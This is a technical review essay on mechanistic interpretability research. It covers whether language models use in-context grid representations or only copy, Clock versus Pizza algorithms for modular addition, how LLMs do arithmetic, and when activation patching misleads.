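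Ransome also combined ablating the three dimensions with removing attention heads. Removing the top 32 "copy heads" reduced accuracy to 28%, and also ablating the dimensions reduced it to 20%, close to chance. When he removed only the top two heads, ablating the dimensions again made performance worse. He infers that something besides those two heads helps build the representation, and that the heads also contribute to the task in another way. That is reasonable for two heads, but Llama has other previous-token heads that could supply the rest of the mixing.

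Ransome misreports the earlier replication. He says that removing induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry, and he attributes the neighbor mixing to induction heads. Arditi found that the grid survived the removal of induction heads and broke down only when he removed previous-token heads. The accuracies Ransome gives for his copy heads also match the previous-token results. The mistake doesn't affect Ransome's own measurements, but his summary omits the evidence that the model can have a clear grid and still perform badly.

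The drop to 69.5% is the best evidence against the grid being a pure byproduct, but the same six-word ring shows how copying alone could produce such a drop. Removing the plane of the hexagon turns words 1 and 4 into the same vector, (½, ¼, ¼, ½, ¼, ¼), so a circuit that looks up the current word can no longer distinguish them. If it retrieves the successors of both equally often, its accuracy falls to 50%, even though it never used the ring as a map. The loss should be smaller in Llama, which has many more dimensions in which to distinguish words.

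The random control doesn't rule this out, since three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain very little of what distinguishes one word from another. A stricter control would remove three dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but don't show the grid.

Another of Ransome's results supports the mixing account. The dimensions that held the grid were similar across runs when the words and their places stayed the same, but barely related when he kept the words and shuffled their places. Neighbor mixing would produce this result because it makes each word's vector depend on the words around it.

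### When the model has the grid but cannot use it

If the model has a general map of the words, it should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this on four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They asked whether the map is inert, meaning that it can be decoded but the model doesn't use it when a new setting requires it.

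In the first experiment, the models only had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that the next word followed directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn. The geometry was about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the second.

Induction circuits offer a simple explanation for the difference. In the first case, the model makes its prediction at the last word of the walk, so an induction head can look up the words that followed it earlier. In the second, formatting tokens come between the last word and the answer, and the token at the answer position never appeared in the walk, so the circuit would first need to retrieve the last word from further back.

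The second experiment gave the models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two steps down". The models reached about 40% accuracy on the 4×4 grid and often did worse elsewhere. For the one-step version of the rule on that grid, choosing at random among the current word's known neighbors would score about 33%. Some models exceeded 75% when Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

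These results show that a model can have the right geometry without being able to use it freely. They don't show that the grid is inert during the original task, because Lepori and colleagues define inertness relative to a prompt, and a representation that is inert for one prompt may be useful for another.

A later paper, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), reports a way to make models use the geometry more. Models were given a walk of 48 to 80 steps over a grid of fruit names, then asked for the word two steps to the right. Before the question came worked demonstrations, each with its own walk, fruit placement and answers, so they could not give away the answer directly. More demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families.

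In the Qwen3 models studied most closely, the demonstrations hardly changed the geometry of the walk. A probe recovered the neighbors about as well with no demonstrations as with 32, and the Dirichlet energy stayed about the same. But probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed to decode the graph on prompts without them, so the demonstrations did change which dimensions held the information.

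Matsutani and colleagues then erased the graph information in these dimensions over twenty rounds, retraining the probe each time. They measured how much more damage this did than erasing unrelated dimensions, and the difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. The same sort of map therefore contributed more to the answer with demonstrations than without them, even though its shape and energy were nearly identical.

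The effect was partial, and the demonstrations also helped in other ways, such as by letting the models rule out some candidates. Matsutani and colleagues point out that the random control does not exclude damage to other information the task needs. The study still shows that Dirichlet energy, which the original timing argument relied on, is a poor guide to whether a model uses a map.

### Do copying and structure inference work together?

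Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) take a third position in *Belief or Circuitry?*, arguing that copying circuits and a representation of the overall structure operate in parallel. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks that switched between a grid and a ring in segments of 100 tokens, and their evidence comes from behavior, PCA and interventions.

As the share of text from the ring increased, the model needed a longer text before it did well on the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as competition between two hypotheses about the structure. But a copying circuit would also need a longer text, because a text with more ring segments has fewer grid transitions to copy. They also found that the model needed more evidence for the grid than for the ring, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures. A copying circuit might also learn the two at different speeds, because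 the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, and walks on the two graphs revisit words and transitions at different rates.

More strikingly, when the two graphs used the same sixteen words in equal proportion, PCA showed both the grid and the ring, in different principal components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues assert that copying would instead produce one blended representation. They report no simulation of this prediction, and a small calculation shows that it is not true in general.

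Suppose seven words in a list are arranged in two rings. In the first ring, each word is next to the words one place away in the list, and in the second, it is next to those two places away. If half the text comes from each ring, neighbor mixing adds a quarter of each of the four neighbors' vectors to every word's vector. PCA then separates the two blended rings, showing the first in components one and two, with 61% of the variance, and the second in components three and four, with 31%.

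The example is unusually tidy because the two rings share the same underlying patterns, which a grid and a ring might not. It still shows that one mechanism can produce two separate pictures. Finding the two structures in perpendicular planes is not evidence of separate mechanisms if the planes come from different principal components, because PCA always makes its components perpendicular. Measuring the angles between independently fitted planes would be more informative, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues list work on this as a next step.

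Their energy measurements also fail to support their explanation. They say that lower normalized energy means that neighbors are closer together, and they predict that the geometry will come to match the graph as the text gets longer, so the energy should fall. For the ring, it rose from 0.785 in a short text to 0.828 in a long one, though this increase is smaller than the reported spread of 0.076.

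Each intervention used two walks, one on each graph, that ended at the same word. It copied the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second. The score measures how far this moved the model's preferences toward the first graph, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch.

| Layer of the patch | Movement toward the first graph |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 |
| 26 | 0.860 |
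| 30 | 0.987 |

The score near the end of the network provides little evidence about mechanism. The model computes its next word from the residual stream at the last position, and by layer 30 of 32 that computation is almost complete. Copying the stream there is therefore nearly the same as copying the answer, whatever process produced it. The score of 0.598 at layer 16 is more informative, but by then an induction head could already have retrieved successors from the first walk.

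Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking at connections that the second text had never shown. The patch made these connections more likely in late layers. But the patched activation came from the first text, which had shown them, usually many times. A copying circuit could therefore have stored the successors in the activation before the researchers moved it.

Their steering experiment is harder to dismiss. They averaged the difference between activations on grid walks and ring walks, then added five times this difference to the activations on new ring walks. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way toward the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it about 2%, and a vector computed with shuffled labels moved it slightly away from the grid. So a single direction influences which graph the model's predictions follow, for many different last words.

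This could be a signal for "grid" as a whole, or it could reflect how often the words occur. A walk on a grid visits the four inner words twice as often as the corners, whereas a walk on a ring visits all words equally often. Words with many connections are also more likely to be neighbors of the current word, so a general boost to them would raise the score. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that their vector was poor at changing the predictions for particular unseen connections, which would fit a general boost.

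*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models sometimes go beyond copying exact pairs of words. The experiment used Gemma-2-27B and a 4×4 grid in which each place had four words instead of one, and each step of the walk emitted one of the four at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighboring places out of the text, then tested the model on those pairs. It still favored words from neighboring places over other words, though somewhat less than for pairs it had seen.

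A circuit that copies only exact pairs can't do this. But the four words at each place had similar meanings, such as four foods or four animals. If a food had followed one animal in the text, a looser copying circuit could predict a food after a different animal because the animals already have similar representations. Hosseini and colleagues also ran no interventions, so they could not test whether the geometry contributed.

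### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful next step would be to repeat that study with four unrelated words at each place, so that the model could learn which words belong together only from their positions in the walk. A text of 2,048 tokens contains each possible pair of neighboring words about 2.7 times on average, so the absence of one pair would be weak evidence that the step is forbidden. If the model gave withheld pairs no advantage, there would be little reason to think it does more than copy in this task.

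If the model favors the pairs withheld from the text, researchers could ablate the dimensions that hold the grid and compare the damage to shown and withheld pairs. Exact copying can supply only the shown pairs, so if the geometry lets the model generalize, removing it should harm the withheld pairs more. This could happen even if the grid came from neighbor mixing. Mixing would make words from the same place resemble each other, and an induction head could then treat them as interchangeable. In that case, the grid would have started as a side effect of copying, and the model would now use it to extend copying to new pairs.

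A second experiment could explain Ransome's drop in accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. Researchers could remove the same three dimensions while fixing the induction heads' attention weights at their values from the normal run. The heads would then attend to the right earlier words even if the ablation had made the current word hard to identify. If accuracy recovered to nearly 89%, that would mean the ablation had mainly disrupted the lookup. If it stayed near 70%, the dimensions would be contributing in some other way, and researchers could look for the components that use them.

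## Does the same circle mean the same algorithm?

Researchers disagree about whether Llama uses its grid of words. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, they agree that networks place numbers on circles and use the circles to find the answer, but disagree about how.

The task is to compute a + b mod p. On a 12-hour clock p is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Researchers usually pick a prime such as 59, train a small network on some of the possible pairs, and test it on the others. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer trained this way. They found that it placed the numbers on several circles, and they proposed that it adds two numbers by adding their angles. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) named this algorithm the Clock and described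 another, the Pizza, that starts from the same circles.

### Adding angles

A circle with frequency k places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa)

On an ordinary clock, k is 1 and each hour is a step of 30°. With k = 5, each step is 150°, so the hours appear around the circle in a different order.

The Clock adds two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

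sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of this new point with c's own point on the circle:

score(c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The multiplication is the difficult part. Zhong and colleagues argue that attention can perform it, because a head multiplies vectors by attention weights that themselves depend on the input.

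### Averaging points

The Pizza avoids multiplying the inputs. It takes the midpoint m of the two numbers' points, and standard identities give

m = (E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite it across the center. For example, hours 2 and 4 and hours 8 and 10 both add up to 6 on a clock, but the first pair's midpoint is (0, 0.87) and the second's is (0, −0.87). The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center, so the network has to give the same answer on both sides of the center. The regions nearest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza.

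Doubling the midpoint's angle solves this, because two opposite directions differ by 180° and doubling turns that into a full circle. Absolute values can do the doubling, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most about 0.17. Networks can compute absolute values easily: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting the absolute values of m's two coordinates gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b). Doing the same with axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine term. The dot product with c's point is then

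score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c)

For hours 2 and 4, the doubled point is (−0.87, 0), which lies at 180°, the position of hour 6. Hours 8 and 10 give the same point.

### Opposite numbers

The Pizza's score differs from the Clock's only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. Hours 1 and 7 are opposite, at 30° and 210°. Their midpoint is the center, so the Pizza scores all twelve candidates at zero and can't distinguish this pair from 2 and 8 or from 3 and 9, which have the same midpoint but different answers. The Clock adds the angles to get 240°, which is 8.

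Other frequencies can fill such gaps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network for p = 59 had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 26 apart, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two.

On a 12-hour clock, extra Pizzas of this kind are not enough to add 1 and 7. Every odd frequency puts 1 and 7 opposite each other, so their average is zero, and every even frequency puts the candidate answers 8 and 2 at the same point, so they tie. Zhong and colleagues found that networks can handle these cases by building a companion circle at twice the original frequency, where 1 and 7 both land at 60°. The network averages these two points and scores each candidate c by the negative dot product of that average with c's point on the original circle. The score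 is −cos(30c° − 60°), which is highest at c = 8.

For any pair, the companion's score is −cos w(a−b) cos w(a+b−c). If a network adds half of this to the Pizza's score, the factor multiplying cos w(a+b−c) becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − ½ cos w(a−b), which is always between 0.5 and 0.75. A Pizza with a strong companion would therefore produce outputs much like a Clock's.

### Two measures and two networks

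Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer, which learned its attention, with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. In both models, the embeddings, which are the vectors assigned to the numbers at the start, lay on almost perfect circles, so you could not have distinguished the models by plotting them.

Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an output score with respect to E_a and E_b. These gradients show how the score would respond to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The Pizza depends only on the sum E_a + E_b, so the two gradients are equal and the similarity is 1. In a pure Clock with one frequency, the similarity for a pair (a, b) is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

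The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the correct answer's score. It divides the typical spread of that score among pairs the same distance apart by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means distance largely determines the score, as expected from the Pizza, while a value near 1 means distance has little effect on it.

| | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
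| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, while the other network's accuracy did not vary with distance. In the same one-circle setup, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is good evidence that the two networks worked differently, because the two algorithms should produce different errors and the errors appeared where expected. The evidence that the other network was a pure Clock is weaker, since its gradient symmetricity was well above zero.

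Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and learned attention in various proportions. Networks with a low proportion of learned attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high proportion tended to use the Clock. The change between them was fairly sharp and came at a higher proportion in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suspected that some networks near the boundary were hybrids. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task had circular embeddings. Some of the rest arranged the numbers on lines or on looping three-dimensional curves that they left for later work.

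### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by running the network's neurons on every possible input. This showed that the neurons double the angle, but not how they do it. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in the weights that explains how.

Each neuron belongs mainly to one frequency. It responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a certain direction, which can be written as a phase φ, and its output weights favor answers according to the doubled phase, 2φ. The neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

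∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos k(a+b−c)

Here φ runs from −π to π, and k is the angular step called w above. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. Their sum gets closer to the exact score as the neurons become more numerous and more evenly spread.

The explanation allowed Yip and colleagues to bound the neurons' error from the weights, without trying every pair of inputs. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also addressed why the outputs of some supposed Pizzas looked more like a Clock's. These networks had secondary frequencies at twice their main ones, which made up for the Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues had seen such companion circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. If the circles can offset the weakness this well, distance irrelevance may misclassify a Pizza that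 has them as a Clock.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, remainders can identify a number if the divisors share no factors. For example, 1 + 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4, and 8 is the only hour on a 12-hour clock with those remainders.

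In their account, each frequency narrows down the answer as a divisor would, and the network chooses the candidate that all the frequencies support. A prime like 59 has no useful divisors, so the match to the theorem is only approximate. A neuron responds to numbers that are near each other on its circle rather than to numbers with the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for a modulus n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. In trained networks, including both Zhong architectures, the number of frequencies grew roughly as log n. Replacing each first-layer neuron with the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b usually didn't reduce the network's accuracy.

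This account describes how frequencies combine but does not specify how a network computes the score for each one. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard graph-search method, which is the same method whether the programmer uses a linked list or a queue. They treat the difference between the Clock and Pizza as a similar variation. In an appendix, they even place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes rather than how. On that description, their result is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues found.

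In December, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally at all (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They looked at the inputs to the neurons that follow attention. For each frequency, these inputs should form a circle if attention has already added the angles, a disc if it has only averaged the embeddings, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the network keeps the two numbers separate.

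The two networks that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza both produced discs, and in each case the top two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variance. A simpler network without attention, which received the two embeddings side by side, produced a torus.

They next trained hundreds of networks of each type and recorded the pair (a, b) that each neuron responded to most strongly. They compared types using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The table also includes their comparisons on Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

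| What they compared | Fixed vs. learned attention | Fixed attention vs. side-by-side network |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with the strongest response | 0.034 | 0.199 |
| Distance of that pair from a = b | 0.071 | 0.632 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.226 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.350 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm, using equivalent shapes. The disc in the released Clock network is strong evidence against the idea that attention finishes adding the angles before the neurons begin. But the last row of the table counts against their conclusion. They call the 0.775 a "very strong difference", and they acknowledge that gradient symmetricity separates the two types of attention better than distance irrelevance does, though not in every case.

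They also describe a likely reason for the difference. In the networks with learned attention, a few neurons respond partly to a term that depends directly on the sum a + b, which requires a product of the two inputs. Such a term could account for very little of the variance and still have a sizable effect on the output. It would be especially useful for nearly opposite numbers, where the midpoint carries almost no signal. That might be why the learned-attention network did well at every distance with only one circle. Researchers could test this by removing the product term and checking whether the new errors occur mostly on nearly opposite pairs.

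So part of the dispute is factual. The present evidence suggests that the supposed Clock networks are mostly Pizzas with some multiplication added, close to the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected.

The rest concerns the level at which two algorithms count as the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all these networks compute one map, from a pair of angles to the angle of their sum, in different ways. Any network that starts with numbers on circles and gives the right answers must do this in some form, so sharing the map is little more than sharing the function. If an algorithm is defined by its steps, the Clock and Pizza are different. A one-frequency Pizza must give the same output for 1 and 7 as for 2 and 8, because its intermediate value is the same for both pairs, while a Clock's intermediate values are 240° and 300°. The coarser description is enough to predict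 how many circles a network will need, but predicting which sums it will get wrong requires knowing its steps.

Researchers still use the distinction. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. All the rules that produced a general solution led to the same computation with circles and angles, not to the Pizza. The effective number of neurons involved ranged from about 154 out of 256 under standard training to 254 when every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. Sager and colleagues describe these as the same algorithm in circuits of different sizes.

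Their networks have no attention and receive the two numbers side by side, like the network that produced a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks of this type score high on distance irrelevance, meaning that their outputs hardly depend on the distance between the inputs. A high score rules out an uncompensated Pizza but leaves several other possibilities. It doesn't show that attention is multiplying anything, since networks without attention also score high.

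### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements that satisfies a few basic laws. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Researchers reached conflicting conclusions about networks trained on groups like this too.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a generalization of the Clock in which the network represents each element of a group as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds the angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2024) examined networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group that contains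 it. For example, the 120 reorderings of five objects fall into five blocks of 24, according to where each moves the first object. A reordering can be identified from the blocks it belongs to under enough different divisions, much as a number can be identified from its remainders.

McCracken and colleagues say this refuted the claim that the matrix account is universal, and they count it as evidence for their own theory, which generalizes cosets. But the same neuron can sometimes fit both descriptions. On a 12-hour clock, a circle with k = 3 turns 90° for each hour, and a rotation matrix describes that turn. The circle also puts 4, 8 and 12 at the same point, and those hours form a coset. So finding coset structure in a network doesn't by itself rule out that the network is also combining matrices. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu and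 colleagues (2024) looked for an account that would unify the two, and tested it by turning it into a proof about the networks' accuracy.

Whether researchers see a circle can depend on how they order the inputs. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, and a network could do this with a Clock that arranges numbers by exponent. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this idea to study transformers trained on modular multiplication. An earlier study had reported that such networks used all frequencies, with no clear sparse pattern.

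### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and two groups of researchers have given very different accounts of how the models do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted each number's activation with a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they called the whole shape a generalized helix.

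To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the first number's activation with the fitted helix for another number. They then measured how much the score for the answer to the new sum rose. Patching in the other number's real activation raised it by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, the same number of principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. Ablating the helix hurt the model about as much as ablating the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such causal role. This is strong evidence that the model uses these periodic features to add.

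Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the answer, a + b, after the equals sign. Middle layers of GPT-J mostly built it, and later layers mostly read it. They took this as compelling evidence for the Clock. But a Pizza also produces a point at the angle of a + b, so the helix for the answer doesn't show which of the two the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication the Clock requires, and that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together.

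Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had examined two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". They used patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic, then replaced everything else with average activations. The circuit that was left kept 96% of performance by their measure. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough.

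Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, and others respond to other features of the numbers. Together, these small effects favor 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns, counting a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the pattern predicts. They also ablated the neurons for one pattern at a time and compared the effect on prompts that fit the pattern with the effect on prompts that don't. They concluded that the unordered combination of these patterns explains most of the models' accuracy.

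Both sides have causal evidence, and the two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs to the top 1% of GPT-J's neurons with such waves, and the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The two sides still disagree about whether the neurons' outputs combine in a systematic way, which we can't determine just by showing that each neuron follows a recognizable rule.

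Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far on this question in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that although the model places the months on a circle, it answers by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around the circle.

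Distributed alignment search located the month, the offset and the answer inside the model. The month and offset combine at layer 18, but a circle of months can't be reliably found at that position until layers 22 to 25. Patching the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Patching an activation from a question about months into an addition problem made the model output a number, which could be 9 or 21 for September, depending on the original sum. That difference would have been lost if the model had already moved around a circle of twelve.

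Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those at layer 18, do most of the adding at that layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the others in that layer left it at 86%. Individually they look like heuristics. For example, one is active when an even and an odd number are added. But together they are more orderly than a bag of unrelated rules. They fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each cluster add up to an arrow that points to the correct sum on that cluster's circle.

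Llama's algorithm isn't clearly a Clock or a Pizza. Its neurons multiply two internal signals. On questions about months, days and hours, the two signals in about 17 of the 28 neurons each come from a different one of the numbers being added, which resembles the multiplication in the Clock. On plain addition, however, each signal in all 28 neurons depends on both numbers.

In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) reproduced both the base-10 circles and the steering of answers with them. Yudin reports that removing the circles' directions at layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy only from 69% to 67%, but also reports a fall to about 25% for what seems to be the same ablation. It therefore remains unclear how much the model relies on the circles.

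*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the shared circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, and as a reason to trust the model on untested sums as long as it keeps using that circuit. This would justify trusting the addition more than the final answer. Llama often gets questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from months questions that Llama had answered incorrectly into addition problems, 63% of the patches produced the right sum (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues have not yet explained.

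## When do ablation and steering mislead?

Much of the evidence about how Llama adds comes from changing its activations and checking how the answer changes. These experiments rely on the rest of the network responding to an edited activation much as it would to a natural one. Otherwise, an intervention can make a direction appear to have a role it doesn't have, or hide its actual role.

### Patching through an unused path

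Suppose a layer has two neurons. On the inputs under study, the first neuron is 1 or −1 and the second is always 0. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0). The rest of the network reads only the second neuron and outputs 0 for both inputs.

A researcher now patches from B into A along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch gives A the same extent along v as B and changes nothing at right angles to v:

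A + (B·v − A·v)v = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The output changes from 0 to −1, which wrongly suggests that the network uses v to distinguish A from B. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, and the second neuron has the same value for both inputs. The patch changes the output only because v mixes the two neurons, so a difference in the first becomes a change in the second. Patching either neuron alone, or both together, leaves the output at 0.

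Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They describe the first neuron as causally disconnected, because its value never affects the output, and the second as dormant, because it hardly varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it did.

They found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups but seems to play no part.

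Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on that MLP anyway, looking for one direction they could patch to make the model behave as if the names were swapped. They also ran it on the residual stream after layer 8, which has to carry the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference.

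| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Prompts on which the preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| all neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction, without the part the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction, without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

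Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. If the MLP normally carried the position of the names, this patch should have had at least some of the intended effect. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself also removed most of the direction's effect, as it would for v in the two-neuron example. Neither problem appeared for the direction in the stream.

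The search may succeed because of where an MLP sits, regardless of what it has learned. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons and write to a stream with 768 entries, so their output matrices ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. Those dimensions can hold information that the model doesn't use. Activity in the remaining dimensions can usually produce any direction in the stream, including ones that this MLP never writes on the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the problem to arise wherever an uninvolved MLP lies between two components that communicate through the stream.

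They found a stronger version in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, when they tried to change which facts it recalled. For example, they might patch from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower to make the model answer "Rome". Across 40 pairs of facts, patching single directions in the MLPs was effective at changing answers, while patching the whole MLP did very little. Each patch is equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights, which may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing layers that did not seem to store it.

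### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the test and the name "illusion". Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers.

The first argument uses a network with three hidden neurons that copies a number x. The neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Suppose we patch activations from x = 5 into a run on x = 1. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, through the neuron the network normally uses. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, but this change comes through the second neuron, which is normally zero.

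Wu and colleagues apply Makelov and colleagues' check to the third neuron, which is the genuine direction. They remove the part of it that the output weights ignore and find that patching along the rest gives only 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. By this calculation, the check would reject the genuine direction.

However, the 80% comes from leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so nothing is lost. But the false direction also gives 5 after the same steps. This network has one output, so its output weights read only one direction, and the check turns every candidate into that direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't pick out the genuine direction here. But the example doesn't show that the check would reject genuine directions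 in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix reads hundreds of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues argue, second, that the direction in GPT-2's MLP hardly worked. It reversed the model's preference on at most 4.2% of prompts, whereas the model gets 91.6% of them right. They are used to interchange-intervention accuracies of around 85%, as in their study of Alpaca, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. That is a reasonable standard for claiming that a network implements an algorithm, but it is less reassuring about factual recall, where the patches did change the model's answers.

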